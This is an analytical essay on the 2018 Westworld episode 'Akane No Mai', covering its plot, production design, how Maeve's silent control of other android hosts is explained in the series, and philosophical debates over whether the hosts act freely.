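# Westworld's "Akane No Mai" (2018) and the autonomy of its hosts

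## The episode and the world it is set in

"Akane No Mai" is the fifth episode of the second season of *Westworld*, a science fiction series that Jonathan Nolan and Lisa Joy created for HBO, based on Michael Crichton's 1973 film of the same name. Dan Dietz wrote the episode, Craig Zobel directed it, and HBO first showed it on 20 May 2018. The Japanese title probably means "Akane's dance", after a geisha who performs one near the end, though Westworld Wiki's *Akane no Mai* gives "deep red dance" as another reading and suggests a play on words. Most of the episode takes place in Shogun World, a theme park in the style of Edo-period Japan whose androids have stopped keeping to their scripts. The central character, Maeve Millay, is an android from a neighbouring Wild West park. She could already give other androids spoken orders that they had to obey, and in this episode she finds that she can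 command them without speaking.

### Delos, the hosts and the people who run them

In the story, a company named Delos owns six parks populated by lifelike androids called hosts. Guests pay heavily to visit and do as they like to the hosts. A guest can befriend a host, sleep with it, rob it or shoot it, and the host's programming prevents it from harming the guest. By the second season, that protection has failed.

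Each host lives on a loop, a scripted storyline that it repeats with small improvisations. A feature by the American Society of Cinematographers describes how, in Westworld, the frontier park where the series begins, the same train pulls in every morning to the same sheriff and the same bartender. Dolores Abernathy, a rancher's daughter, greets her father every morning, until one day the host who used to tend bar has taken over the role of her father. Each host also has an invented past. Its most important part is the cornerstone, the key memory around which the park's staff build a personality. Sakura, a young dancer in this episode, has Snow Lake as her cornerstone. Although she is an android and was never born, she remembers it as her birthplace and the only place where she ever knew peace.

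Delos staff run all this from the Mesa, a headquarters with laboratories. Their quickest tool is the voice command, which a host must obey. When a technician says "freeze all motor functions", the host stops moving. After a violent day, staff repair the host's body, wipe its memory and send it back to the start of its loop. The wipes are imperfect, and much of the first season follows hosts who begin to remember. For deeper changes, a technician edits the host's code on a tablet, which can make it cleverer, dull its sense of pain or replace its temperament. A person's administrative privileges determine how much of a host's code and directives they can read and change. Each host also has an explosive charge in its spine as a last resort.

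A host who gains access to these tools, or control of a technician who has access, can use any of them on other hosts. Both of the episode's main stories depend on this.

Nolan and Joy worked out much of this before they shot the pilot. In *Infinite Westworld* (2018), a live recording of a screenwriting podcast, Nolan told John August that they drew maps of the park and a flow chart of the company, then set aside two days to figure out what consciousness is, which "did not quite work out". He was joking, but the series does have fairly definite rules about who can command a host and much vaguer ones about when a host is awake, meaning that it knows what it is and no longer simply follows its loop.

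### Maeve before Shogun World

Maeve (Thandiwe Newton) begins the series as the madam of the Mariposa, the saloon and brothel in Westworld's main town, Sweetwater. In an earlier loop she was a homesteader with a small daughter, until a guest known as the Man in Black killed them both. Staff wiped her memory and gave her a new part. The memory returns in the first season, triggered by a line from Shakespeare that Dolores whispers to her, "These violent delights have violent ends". Maeve discovers that she is taken to the repair laboratories each time she dies, so she repeatedly gets herself killed to wake up there, and she charms and threatens two technicians, Felix Lutz and Sylvester, into altering her. In the sixth episode, "The Adversary", they raise her intelligence and pain tolerance, and notice that someone has already secretly changed her code. In the eighth, "Trace Decay", she has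 them grant her administrative privileges and remove the explosive from her spine. She then returns to the park and tries her new power on the hosts around her.

Maeve could already command other hosts by voice in "Trace Decay", which HBO showed in November 2016, a year and a half before "Akane No Mai". In Shogun World, she discovers that she can also command them without speaking.

In the first season's finale, Maeve fights her way out of the Mesa with the bandit Hector Escaton and his gunfighter Armistice, both hosts. On the way, Bernard Lowe, who heads the department that manages host behaviour and is a host himself, tells her that someone wrote the escape into her programming. She refuses to believe him and boards the train that would take her off the site. Then she sees a mother and daughter and gets off to look for her own child, though she knows the child belonged to a storyline. Nolan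 described this decision to TVLine in *Westworld EPs Tackle Burning Finale Q* (2016) as "potentially the first real choice" she has ever made. That night, Dolores shoots Robert Ford, the park's creative director and surviving founder, and hosts start killing guests.

By the fifth episode of the second season, Maeve is back with Hector and Armistice. Felix, Sylvester and Lee Sizemore, a reluctant guide who wrote the parks' storylines, are also with her. They have strayed across Westworld's border into snow, and a samurai is running at them with his sword drawn.

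### What happens in the episode

The episode opens with a scene set after the rest of its events. A Delos team has retaken the Mesa, and Bernard watches technicians pull the control units, the hosts' artificial brains, out of a long row of bodies. Antoine Costa, one of the team, tells its leader, Karl Strand, that about a third of the hosts they have recovered are blank, as if they had never held any data, and that fire has destroyed the Cradle, which stored every host's backup. Strand wants his people to return the remaining hosts to their original loops and put them back to work. The season has yet to show what happened at the Mesa and how much of it Bernard did.

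The story then returns to the snow. The swordsman is Musashi (Hiroyuki Sanada), a ronin, or masterless samurai, and his gang lassoes the whole party. Maeve tells him to lower his sword and call off his men. He slowly lowers it, and she tells her friends that she has things under control, but he then orders his men to gag her. On the march into town, Sizemore suggests that her command failed because she gave it in English. Hosts have dozens of languages in their code, he says, and these ones should have switched to English as soon as he spoke. They didn't, which means the trouble in Westworld has spread.

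In the town, Musashi cuts down a police officer and robs a geisha house. Its mistress, Akane (Rinko Kikuchi), stands up to him. When his men decide to take Sakura as well, Maeve walks in and tells everyone, in Japanese, to stop fighting and behave like civilised people. Akane sees something of herself in Maeve and agrees.

After tea, an emissary arrives from the Shogun, the local warlord, to buy Sakura outright. Akane, who found the girl starving on the street and raised her, refuses to sell. Sizemore whispers to Maeve that this begins a narrative called "Army of Blood", in which Akane has to give Sakura up. Instead, Akane bows, draws a long pin from her hair and drives it through the emissary's eye. Sizemore is astonished, but he quickly suggests that they all run to Snow Lake, which soothes Sakura and has an entrance to the service tunnels that Maeve needs to reach her daughter.

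They plan to leave after dark, but the Shogun's ninjas arrive first. Maeve orders the attackers aloud, in Japanese, to fight one another, and they do. Another ninja grabs her from behind and covers her mouth. Close to blacking out, she wills him to kill himself, and he impales himself. The surviving ninjas escape with Sakura.

Next the Shogun's army marches into town, and Sizemore protests that it never does this. Musashi, Hector and Armistice go out to fight it as a distraction and are captured while the others slip out the back. Sizemore now wants to forget Sakura and head for the tunnels. Maeve tells him he can't keep giving hosts people to love and then complain when they love them. He answers that it's only code. She says her own code makes her care only about herself, yet she is risking her life for someone else's girl.

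At the camp they find the Shogun leaking cortical fluid, the liquid inside a host's head, from one ear. He is visibly unwell but still shrewd. He has heard about the witch who commands with her voice, so he has deafened his soldiers. He tells Akane he will let her have Sakura if she dances for him. While the two women prepare, Sakura shows them her back, where his men have carved a cherry tree, which is what her name means. Maeve tells Akane about the world outside the park and offers her a way into it, but Akane looks at Sakura and declines.

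Akane and Sakura have barely begun to dance when the Shogun runs Sakura through with his sword and tells Akane that he has returned Sakura as promised. He makes Akane keep dancing. She dances beautifully, moving closer with each pass until she can reach him, then pulls a serrated pin from her headdress and saws through his head at the jaw. His samurai force her and Maeve to their knees and raise their swords. Maeve says nothing, but the two executioners kill each other. The other men in the enclosure do the same, and each winner kills himself. One of them lives long enough to strike a gong, and the rest of the army comes running. As the episode ends, Maeve pulls a sword out of the ground. She told Sizemore earlier that she was finding a new voice, and she now says they will use it.

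A second story runs between these scenes. Dolores, who leads her own band of hosts, has come back to Sweetwater for the train, which she plans to drive to the Mesa to recover her father. Teddy Flood, the gunslinger whose loop made him her sweetheart, asks her to leave the war and go away with him. She tells him that her family's cattle once caught a disease and asks what he would have done. He says he would have sheltered the weak ones, but her father burned them. They spend the night together, and before dawn she has her men hold Teddy down while a captive technician rewrites his personality on a tablet. The technician warns her that Teddy may break down after changes this extreme without a full reset. She cries and tells the technician to go ahead.

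### A park copied from another park

Shogun World looks familiar to Maeve's party almost at once. The sand garden outside the geisha house has a butterfly raked into it, and the saloon in Westworld is called the Mariposa, Spanish for butterfly. Musashi's robbery copies Hector's robbery of the saloon, which guests in Westworld could watch day after day, and TheWrap's *‘Westworld’: Thandie Newton, Rinko Kikuchi on the ‘Fun’* calls the staging "almost a shot-for-shot remake" of the first-season version. Musashi's archer, Hanaryo, takes off her hat to show a dragon tattoo where Armistice has a snake. "It's us," says Armistice. Akane is Maeve's counterpart, and Sakura is the counterpart of Clementine Pennyfeather, the young woman Maeve used to look after at the Mariposa.

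Sizemore grumpily admits that he may have borrowed a bit from Westworld. "You try writing 300 stories in three weeks," he says, as quoted by Cinema St. Louis. Its review concludes that all the Delos parks are rough copies of one another. The episode compares only two of them, though nothing in Sizemore's manner suggests that he took more trouble over the rest. Joy told August that she and Nolan use the character to make fun of themselves as writers.

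The crew deliberately extended Sizemore's hasty copying to the sets, costumes and music. They built the Japanese village beside the Sweetwater set at Melody Ranch, an old film lot in California, and gave some Sweetwater buildings new fronts, so that an actor could enter a building in one park and leave it in the other. The costume designer, Sharen Davis, reused the Westworld palette. She made Maeve a silver kimono with crimson flowers that recalls the character's saloon dresses, and told the Television Academy in *Far East of Westworld* that its colours "don't exist in traditional Japanese kimonos". The composer Ramin Djawadi had scored Hector's robbery with an orchestral version of the Rolling Stones' "Paint It Black", and he rearranged it for Musashi's robbery with shamisen, koto, taiko drums and shakuhachi flutes. A cover of "C.R.E.A.M.", by the hip-hop group Wu-Tang Clan, accompanies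 Akane's dance.

Other choices came from Japanese film. In the Motion Picture Association's *Westworld's Production Designer Breaks Down Season 2*, the production designer Howard Cummings recalls that the Shogun was going to live in a palace until Nolan thought of a war camp with curtain walls, for which the designers studied Akira Kurosawa's *Throne of Blood* and *Ran*. Sergio Leone's Western *A Fistful of Dollars* had retold Kurosawa's samurai film *Yojimbo* so closely that Kurosawa sued. SlashFilm's *How The Parallels Between Westworld And Shogun World Reflect...* treats Sizemore's "cribbing" as a nod to the long history of borrowing between the two genres, both of which Nolan grew up on.

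Even the hosts' words are copied. When Akane comforts the injured Sakura, she tells her a story about crossing the sea to become whoever she wants to be. Maeve used to give Clementine the same speech, and she finishes it for Akane. Den of Geek's *Westworld season 2 episode 5 review* rightly finds the moment very touching, but both women are reciting lines Sizemore wrote. The same review observes that Sizemore spends the episode explaining what is supposed to be happening. Viewers know that Akane should have surrendered Sakura, and that the army should have stayed out of town, only because he tells them. His surprise is good evidence that a host has left its script. It is weaker evidence that the host has chosen to, since the Shogun has also left his script and he is malfunctioning, with fluid running out of his ear.

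## How Maeve commands other hosts, and where it fails

### The orders in Shogun World

Maeve gives her first order in Shogun World to Musashi, in English, and it is unclear whether he obeys even the first half of it. He lowers his sword before he has her gagged, but he may have done so only because he had just roped six prisoners and had little need to keep it drawn.

Sizemore blames the language when Maeve's order fails. Her languages lie near the surface of her code because a madam must be able to talk to any guest, while other hosts' languages are buried deeper. The Avocado's *Westworld S02E05 Review* (2018) questions this, joking that the ronin could then have taken Robert Ford captive because his Japanese wasn't good enough. The joke is fair, but Sizemore can partly answer it, since the ronin would normally have switched to English for Ford. On this account, Maeve's order failed because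 the switching had broken down.

The gag is a simpler obstacle. Maeve can't give voice commands with a cloth over her mouth, which leaves her as helpless as the two technicians walking beside her. Her appeal for calm in the geisha house, made in Japanese, does work, but it may not be a command. Akane has her own reason to agree, and Maeve has always been good at ordinary persuasion.

The ninja attack gives a clearer result. SlashFilm's *'Westworld' Review* notes that Maeve seems to sense the attackers before they appear. This ability is new. The ninjas' obedience to her spoken Japanese is the best evidence in the episode for Sizemore's explanation. When one ninja covers her mouth, she again cannot speak, and this time her attacker is also killing her. Her eyes roll back, and HBO's captions describe "dreamlike whispering" just before he impales himself, a detail noted in Refinery29's *Was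 Maeve Mind Controlling Her Daughter On Westworld?* Afterwards Sizemore tells her, "That was no voice command," a line Grubbs quotes in *‘Westworld’ May Have Already Explained This Host's Terrifying New Power*. The surviving ninjas call her a witch as they retreat.

Maeve next uses her power in the Shogun's tent, where she silently tries to wake Akane while telling her about the outside world. Akane recoils, which The Avocado attributes to fear of losing her bond with Sakura. Cinema St. Louis describes the reaction as "confused terror". Maeve doesn't press her, though she could presumably have tried to force her, so this may be a refusal that Maeve respected rather than a command that failed.

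By then the Shogun has deafened his soldiers to protect them from Maeve's commands, though recaps disagree about how. SlashFilm and DIRECTV's *Westworld Season 2 episode 5 recap* say that he had their ears cut off, Fandom's *‘Westworld’: Maeve Finds a New Superpower in Shogun World* says that he burned them off, and Den of Geek says that he ordered the men to mutilate themselves. Westworld Wiki says only that he deafened them. The precaution would have made sense a day earlier, but, as DIRECTV observes, he doesn't know that Maeve no longer needs her victims to hear her. His ninjas had watched one of their own kill himself without a word from her, but they either missed the significance or didn't report it.

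When the executioners raise their swords, Maeve simply concentrates, and the two men visibly struggle before they give in. The night before, she had controlled one man while close to blacking out. Now she is calm, controls a crowd, and, as Grubbs points out, no longer has to look at the people she is controlling. The rest of the army can evidently hear the gong, so either the Shogun deafened only the men around him or the writers forgot that he had deafened his army.

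### The mesh network and the back door

Nobody in the episode explains how Maeve commands other hosts, but the season premiere, "Journey into Night", had given viewers a strong hint four weeks earlier. In it, Bernard is helping Charlotte Hale, Delos's executive director, find Dolores's father, Peter Abernathy. He tells her that all hosts have "a subconscious link to the closest hosts around them", which lets them pass on basic information "like ants in a colony". Through this mesh network, one host can send out a request for Abernathy's location, its neighbours query their own neighbours, and the request travels across the park until it reaches him. Grubbs adds that the network's everyday purpose is to help hosts avoid each other so that one storyline doesn't interrupt another.

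Real mesh networks do something similar. Inverse explained after the premiere that a signal jumps from node to node, and users can get online without relying on a major provider. The same article discussed Bernard's ant comparison and raised the possibility that the hosts were a superorganism, a colony that acts as a single unit. The comparison helps explain the network but is less useful for explaining Maeve's role, because no ant is in charge. *'Westworld': Maeve's New Powers Explained by Hive Mind Psychology*, by Sloat, instead compared Maeve to a honeybee queen, which gives off chemicals that alter the workers' behaviour.

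Most reviewers who offered an explanation in May 2018 attributed Maeve's new power to the hosts' network. Francisco, in *‘Westworld’ Season 2*, called the power "synthetic telepathy". Cinema St. Louis thought the mechanism was obvious in retrospect, though how Maeve had acquired it remained a mystery.

The mesh network is a good explanation of how an order could reach a soldier who can't hear, but it doesn't explain why he obeys. Bernard describes a system for sharing basic information, and a host who passes on Abernathy's whereabouts isn't instructing anyone. Every other host in the park uses the same link all day without making anyone impale themselves.

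The Daily Dot's *Maeve has a new level of control on 'Westworld'* (2018) suggested that Maeve commands other hosts, by voice and by thought, through the same back door in their code that Ford uses, without knowing that it exists. In the first season, Ford silently steers a host rattlesnake around the desert to impress a host boy modelled on his younger self. Later, Bernard has Clementine hold Ford at gunpoint, but she can't shoot him, because Ford can take control of her, Bernard and every other host through the back door. According to Westworld Wiki's *Clementine Pennyfeather*, he shuts her down with a sentence about a piano that doesn't murder its player. He then talks Bernard into shooting himself.

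The two theories fit together fairly well, since the network would carry the order and the back door would make the host obey it. The rattlesnake had already shown that a host can take a silent instruction from someone with the right access. In May, nobody could tell whether Maeve had that access or some ability of her own.

### What "Kiksuya" reveals

In the eighth episode, "Kiksuya", which HBO showed three weeks after "Akane No Mai", Maeve is lying on an operating table in the Mesa, close to death. A Delos technician named Roland has examined her code and found an anomaly. "She was out there reprogramming hosts on the fly," he tells Hale, adding that she was reading their code, changing their directives and seeing through their eyes. HuffPost's *'Westworld' Shares Explanation Behind Maeve's Jedi-Superbot Powers* explains that Hale is so interested because the code gives Maeve administrative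 access to the park, which nobody at Delos has been able to get. A copy of Ford's mind that survived in the Cradle after his death had been blocking the company's attempts.

The mesh network explains only half of how Maeve commands other hosts. The other half is that she changes their directives, and her victims act on the new ones without deciding to obey. This would account for the executioners who fight the impulse and then carry it out anyway. It also connects the episode's two stories in a way that a first-time viewer couldn't have seen. Maeve can change other hosts with a moment's concentration, while Dolores needs a captive technician, a tablet and several men to hold Teddy down before she can change him.

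The same episode demonstrates Roland's remark about seeing through other hosts' eyes. Akecheta, the leader of the Ghost Nation, a tribe of Native American hosts in Westworld, spends most of it telling his life story to Maeve's daughter. In the last minutes, viewers learn that he has also been talking to Maeve, who is miles away on the table and listening through the girl. Hale and Roland are standing next to Maeve as she listens. Refinery29 suggests that Maeve found her daughter the way Bernard had proposed to find Abernathy, by passing a query from one host to the next, but leaves open whether she did so on purpose.

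"Kiksuya" doesn't reveal where the code came from. HuffPost asked Simon Quarterman, who plays Sizemore, whether it had been in Maeve since the first season, when someone designed her to leave the park, or whether she had developed it along the way. He replied that he was "a little fuzzy" himself. Felix and Sylvester's work on her may not fully explain it, since somebody had been in her code before them. Ford is the obvious suspect. In the ninth episode he leaves a message for Maeve in Bernard's mind, and Westworld Wiki's *The Passenger* describes her in the finale as "having been empowered by Ford". But that would explain only what she can do after the message, and she had killed the Shogun's men well before it.

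### Where the power stops

Roland's account makes Sizemore's language rule harder to understand. If Maeve is editing a host's directives, it isn't clear why she would need to do it in Japanese. Yet The Daily Dot took her silent order to the executioners to be in Japanese, and Sloat, writing after the sixth episode, still thought Maeve had to think in her target's primary language. Perhaps a spoken command depends on the host understanding the words and a silent one doesn't, but the season leaves this somewhat ambiguous.

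Language was also the favourite explanation for Maeve's earlier failure to command a group of Ghost Nation warriors, who ignored her before she reached Shogun World. Francisco and Sloat both thought she had spoken the wrong language. "Kiksuya" offers a better reason, because it shows that Akecheta began to wake decades ago and has been waking others ever since. HuffPost concludes that Maeve can really control only hosts who haven't fully woken up.

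Maeve's control fails most clearly with Lawrence, an outlaw who rides with the Man in Black. In the seventh episode, "Les Écorchés", she turns the Man in Black's hosts against him, but she can't control Lawrence in the same way. If being awake protects him, Dolores should also be out of Maeve's reach, though according to HuffPost, Dolores's followers would probably be more vulnerable.

The rule is neat but hard to test, because the series is vague about when a host counts as awake. If a viewer learns that Lawrence is awake mainly from his resistance, that resistance can't also be evidence for the rule. Akane's case doesn't help much either. Cinema St. Louis judged that she was not quite self-aware, and she still shrank from Maeve's silent approach, but Maeve was offering her something rather than giving her an order.

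Den of Geek proposed another limit, that a host leaking cortical fluid might be immune to Maeve's commands. The Shogun is the only such host in the episode, and oddly, Maeve never visibly tries to control him.

In *Westworld 2.05*, Cranmer (2018) asked why Maeve's commands worked on some hosts and not others. He could accept that they failed on the deaf soldiers, but not on the Ghost Nation, and he found her new voice "almost too easy". Later episodes explain the Ghost Nation's resistance. Bernard had described the mesh network in the premiere, so the writers did not invent it to get Maeve out of a chokehold.

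The timing is harder to defend. Maeve discovers the silent command just when she needs it, then hardly uses it for most of a day. She doesn't use it to save her friends from capture, or to stop the Shogun after he kills Sakura. She takes control of his men only when there is a sword above her own neck. Some of this can be excused. Sakura dies too suddenly for anyone to prevent it, Maeve may not trust a skill that she has used once to kill, and she may feel that the Shogun is Akane's to deal with. If Den of Geek is right about cortical fluid, she couldn't have stopped him anyway, though she could have stopped his guards. Roland's explanation, administrative access, accounts for what Maeve can do to the soldiers but not for the delay, which still looks like a decision made for the sake of the final scene.

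### What Delos does with the code

Once Roland has copied the code, Delos no longer needs Maeve. Rayner recounts in *‘Westworld’ Season 2, Episode 9 ‘Vanishing Point’ Recap* that Hale has him load it into Clementine. The choice is cruel because Maeve was fond of Clementine. In the first season, Delos staff held a demonstration to show that hosts had become dangerous. They had another host beat Clementine to provoke a violent response, then lobotomised her. Security men shot her in the seventh episode of the second season. Roland now repairs her for a second demonstration, in which she impresses Hale by making a group of hosts, 15 according to Westworld Wiki, kill one another.

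Hale uses Clementine in earnest in the finale, "The Passenger". Hundreds of hosts have gathered in a valley to pass through the Door, an opening to a virtual world where their minds can live on without their bodies. Clementine rides along the line of waiting hosts, and those she passes attack each other. DeLucci's *Westworld Season 2 Finale, "The Passenger"* (2018) calls the ride "beautifully filmed and chilling". Armistice shoots Clementine dead, but the killing continues. Westworld Wiki counts at least 211 victims.

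In the comments under DeLucci's review, readers tried to work out why Maeve, who is also in the valley, can't cancel the effect. Dan Hull recalled that Delos had made its version self-replicating. Maeve's influence reaches only nearby hosts and lasts only while she keeps it up, whereas Delos's version spreads from each infected host to the next without anyone directing it. That fits what happens on screen and explains why shooting Clementine achieves so little.

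Delos has copied Maeve's access without her judgement. Maeve could order the Shogun's soldiers to kill each other without affecting Akane, who was a few feet away. Clementine, who carries the copied code, doesn't choose her targets, and by this point she hardly seems to be a person who could. The code isn't tied to Maeve's purposes, so the power that took her out of her loop works just as well for a company that wants to destroy the hosts. Hale had no other way to get administrative access, and she got it because Maeve had it and was lying on a table where Roland could read her code.

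Being awake may not protect a host from Delos's copy of Maeve's ability. According to Westworld Wiki, Hector, Armistice and Hanaryo try to resist the infection but eventually fail. Either they were never as awake as Lawrence, or Delos's copy can overcome whatever stopped Maeve from commanding him.

Maeve reaches the valley only because she can still use her original ability to command other hosts. Earlier in the finale, as Roland prepares to kill her, she summons three decommissioned hosts to the laboratory. One of them kills him, and the others repair her. When the infected crowd comes for her daughter, Maeve freezes it long enough for the girl to reach the Door. Delos guards shoot Maeve just as the girl gets through.

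## Whether Maeve and the other hosts are free

### The scripted escape

When Bernard tells Maeve that someone wrote her escape, he has the evidence on a tablet. It lists the steps of her storyline, with words such as COERCE and RECRUIT highlighted. Maeve has just coerced two technicians and recruited two bandits, believing both were her own idea. Favard notes in *The maze wasn't made for you* that the tablet shows nothing after MAINLAND INFILTRATION, the step where the first season ends, and that the second season never returns to the matter.

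Jonathan Nolan thinks Maeve's freedom starts when she leaves the train. Swales, in *Westworld creators answer one of the big questions about Maeve’s free will*, quotes him at PaleyFest, a television festival in Los Angeles, in March 2017, calling that moment "the first decision she's ever made" and "the first free will". He wouldn't say whether Dolores had also achieved free will. The camera work was meant as a clue. According to Uproxx's *Want To Know The Answer To Maeve’s ‘Westworld’ Decision Before 2018?*, the crew used a Steadicam, a stabilised camera rig, for hosts who were following their programming and handheld cameras for hosts who had left it. Nolan explained that the Steadicam leads Maeve onto the train, but once she starts to decide, the camera only keeps pace with her.

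The writers' intent doesn't explain why Maeve's going back for her daughter should be any freer than leaving, since Delos gave her the daughter too. Martín Gracia (2021) makes this objection in *Cyborgs vs Humans in Westworld (2016-)*, where she calls the bond artificial and holds that it still shapes what Maeve does after she wakes. Maeve has no free desires if a desire can be free only when nothing caused it.

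### Two accounts of freedom

Humans may not be free either. Determinism is the view that earlier causes fix everything that happens, including what people decide. Many philosophers have thought that a person acts freely only if she could have done something else, and if determinism is true, it seems nobody ever could. Nolan has some sympathy with this. Mellor, reporting on a London screening of the second season's finale, quotes him saying that the idea of humans without free will began as "a bit of a science-fiction conceit", but then he and Joy read about the experimental evidence for it.

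The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt thought that freedom and determinism were compatible. An excerpt from *Westworld and Philosophy* (2018) on IAI, the website of the Institute of Art and Ideas, applies his view to Maeve. It starts with two levels of desire. A man who wants to punch his friend has a first-order desire. If he also wishes to be rid of the urge, he has a second-order desire, a desire about a desire. Frankfurt calls a creature that simply follows its first-order desires a wanton. A person, in his sense, cares which of her desires she acts on. She is free when she acts without coercion on a motive she identifies with, even if the motive has a cause.

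A programmer can easily give a host first-order desires, so most hosts are wantons. IAI counts Hector and Armistice among them, because Maeve altered their scripts and they fought for her to the end without asking about the risks or showing any wish of their own to escape. Maeve becomes a person when she leaves the train, choosing between her desire to escape and her desire to find her daughter.

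This isn't quite enough, because a wanton can also want two things at once. A tired, hungry dog wants to sleep and to eat, and the stronger urge wins. IAI's suggestion that Maeve doesn't want to be a mother who would leave her child behind is a better argument, because it concerns what sort of person she wants to be. Thandiwe Newton had a similar idea in ET's *How 'Westworld' Liberated Thandie Newton*. She wasn't sure that Maeve went back for her daughter at all, and thought Maeve "just wants to challenge her own desires", which would be a very clear example of what Frankfurt calls a second-order desire.

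In *A Place to Be Free*, Crabill distinguishes weak autonomy from strong autonomy. A host whose own code makes it act has weak autonomy, as does an animal acting on instinct, because the cause is inside it. A tumbleweed blown by the wind has no autonomy. The word comes from the Greek for "self" and "law", and strong autonomy, which Crabill calls self-determination, requires the agent to be the author of the laws it follows. During her escape, Maeve pursued a goal that was inside her, but she hadn't chosen it.

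Crabill takes the idea of giving oneself a law from Immanuel Kant, and his account of how anyone could do it from the contemporary philosopher Christine Korsgaard. For Korsgaard, a self-aware creature can step back from its impulses, so when it feels the desire to run, it also has to decide whether to run. On the train, Maeve can step back in this way for the first time. Thinking of her daughter gives her a possible new aim, which she can adopt or reject.

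Bernard's ability to predict what Maeve will do seems to threaten all this. Korsgaard replies that a prediction doesn't help the person who has to act, because she must still make up her mind. This is a good reply, but it applies equally to the escape, when Maeve was also making up her mind, or thought she was, and Crabill says she wasn't self-determined then. So the difference must be whether she could have rejected the goal. That is a sensible standard, and it also answers Martín Gracia's objection, since Maeve doesn't have to invent her love for her daughter as long as she can refuse it.

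Both accounts cover only the first season, so applying them to "Akane No Mai" goes further than either writer did. The episode raises problems for both accounts.

### Love that somebody wrote

Maeve risks the search for her daughter to save Sakura, whom she has just met. Sizemore claims that love between hosts is only code. Maeve treats her choice as an answer to him, because her own code is supposed to make her selfish.

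The case for Maeve's freedom is weaker than it sounds, because Delos staff also wrote her earlier role as a mother, and she may be acting on that older code. Sizemore notices a different weakness and remarks, "so much for your so-called daughter". Maeve threatens to snap him like a twig if he mentions the girl again.

Sizemore's own argument is worse, though, because showing where Maeve's love came from doesn't show that it doesn't count. Den of Geek, in an article about Akane, notes that Maeve already knows somebody made up her family. She goes after her daughter anyway and helps Akane do the same for Sakura. That is very close to what Frankfurt meant by identifying with a desire. It also meets Crabill's condition, because Maeve has a real opportunity to reject the goal. Sizemore is urging her to give it up and offering her a shorter route to the thing she wants most.

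### Akane's script and her refusal

Akane is a harder case. She kills the emissary when her storyline requires her to give in, and Den of Geek credits her with "freshly earned free will". But Sizemore wrote her devotion to Sakura, and she is just willing to go further for it now. In Crabill's terms, she is acting on an internal goal, and nothing in the scene suggests that she has reflected on that goal. When a horrified Musashi asks what she has done, she only wants to discuss what they should do next. A wanton might react that way, but so might someone who had reflected on her goals and now had to deal with the killing.

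Akane and Maeve share a speech about crossing the sea, which Maeve used on guests at the Mariposa in the first season. Crabill reads Maeve's version as foreshadowing her escape, and connects it with the new voice that she slowly recognises as her own. His reading in particular is harder to maintain because Akane has the same speech.

People can mean words that someone else wrote, as couples do when they recite traditional wedding vows. Akane gives her speech to comfort an injured girl whom the script would have had her surrender, not to entertain a customer. But a viewer can't take the speech as evidence that she is free.

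Maeve silently tries to wake Akane, reaching into her mind before Akane has agreed to anything. Akane refuses because, as Rappler's *Recap* explains, her life with Sakura is her story and she doesn't want one without Sakura. Maeve accepts this, saying that some things are too precious to lose, "even to be free."

In ET's *Thandie Newton Reflects on Her 'Punishing,' Standout 'Westworld' Episode*, Newton describes Akane's refusal as a "decision not to believe that her story is fake". If she is right, Frankfurt and Crabill would probably reach different judgments about it. Akane loves Sakura wholeheartedly and acts on that love without being forced, which is most of what Frankfurt requires. Crabill wants her to be able to examine the law she lives by, and she has turned down the chance to do so. The choice seems to be hers, but she makes it with very little information, and it is hard to say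 how much she understood of what she was refusing.

Akane refuses Maeve again in the next episode, "Phase Space". Sakura is dead, and Akane has cut out her heart and carried it to a shrine at Snow Lake. Maeve asks her to come and make a home somewhere safe. According to Westworld Wiki's *Phase Space*, Akane answers that her daughter's spirit is there, "And the choice belongs to me. Because of you." This is better evidence of her freedom than the first refusal, because she has now seen what Maeve can do and no longer has a living girl to protect. Part of her answer again comes from Maeve, who said earlier that day that everyone deserves to choose their fate, but this time Akane picked up the words herself.

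### What Dolores does to Teddy

Dolores has Teddy rewritten without asking him. He tries to shout her name while one of her men covers his mouth, and she tells him, "To grow, we all need to suffer." In the first season, Ford gave much the same reason for keeping the hosts in the park, saying they would need to suffer more before they could leave. Cinema St. Louis called rewriting Teddy "even more monstrous" than shooting him would have been.

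By the next morning Teddy approves of the change. In "Phase Space" he tells Dolores that the man who used to ride the train was "built weak and born to fail", and that she fixed him. Then he shoots a prisoner in the head without being asked to. This is a serious problem for Frankfurt's account. Teddy prefers his new desires and nobody is forcing him now, so he would appear to be free. But Dolores had a technician put those desires there, and perhaps the approval as well. Frankfurt's critics have long raised cases where a manipulator installs both the desire and the endorsement. One reply is that Teddy isn't really reflecting. Rolling Stone's *‘Westworld’ Recap* finds "something vacant" in James Marsden's face and describes the new Teddy as almost simple-minded.

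Crabill's account copes better. Teddy is following laws that Dolores wrote, and he had no opportunity to refuse them.

He finds one later, in the ninth episode, when he aims at a fleeing Ghost Nation warrior and then lowers his gun, as Westworld Wiki's *Vanishing Point* recounts. Afterwards he tells Dolores that she made him into a monster. She says she did it so that he could survive, and he asks what use survival is if they become as bad as humans. He can't bring himself to hurt her, so he turns the gun on himself. Teddy has judged the character she gave him and refused to go on living as it, which no wanton could do. He also tells her that he remembers everything, back to the day Arnold Weber, the park's other founder, first switched him on and he saw her across the room. She has been his cornerstone ever since. Dolores could change almost everything about him except his love for her,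 which made him want to leave her war and eventually leave her too.

### The men whom Maeve overrides

Maeve looks very good compared with Dolores, and most of the case for her rests on that comparison. The Mary Sue's *In “Akane No Mai” Maeve Uses Her Power Over Hosts for Good* argues that Maeve uses her power only to protect herself or other hosts, while Dolores erases those who won't follow her. It also defends Maeve's failure to save Sakura, on the grounds that stepping in sooner would have taken away Akane's agency. The review adds that "in anyone else's hands, this power would concern me," and four episodes later Delos gives the power to someone else.

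Maeve's freedom has grown with her power over other hosts, but by the end of the episode she uses that freedom to take away the freedom of the soldiers in the Shogun's camp. Stopping the two executioners is clearly self-defence, but killing everyone else in the enclosure, including the winner of each fight, is much harder to excuse. Westworld Wiki counts at least 22 dead soldiers in the episode. In the finale, she freezes a whole crowd without killing anyone. She may not have known in the Shogun's camp that she could do that silently, but she doesn't appear to try.

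Maeve had angrily rejected Sizemore's argument about code when he applied it to Sakura. She would have to rely on the same argument to say that the soldiers were wantons running a program, who had no freedom to lose when she replaced one set of orders with another. The executioners also struggle against her before they give in, so something in them objects. The Mary Sue's defence has the same weakness, since it would be odd to let Sakura die out of respect for Akane's agency and then give no weight to the agency of two dozen men.

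Newton told The Hollywood Reporter that the characters in Shogun World "are also breaking free from their loops", and that one person who speaks the truth inspires others. IBTimes' *‘Westworld’ Season 2 Spoilers* takes her remarks as a sign that Maeve is helping other hosts become independent. Newton thinks Dolores will liberate only those who do what Dolores thinks is right, while Maeve is interested in liberating herself, and "if that happens to chime with others? Great."

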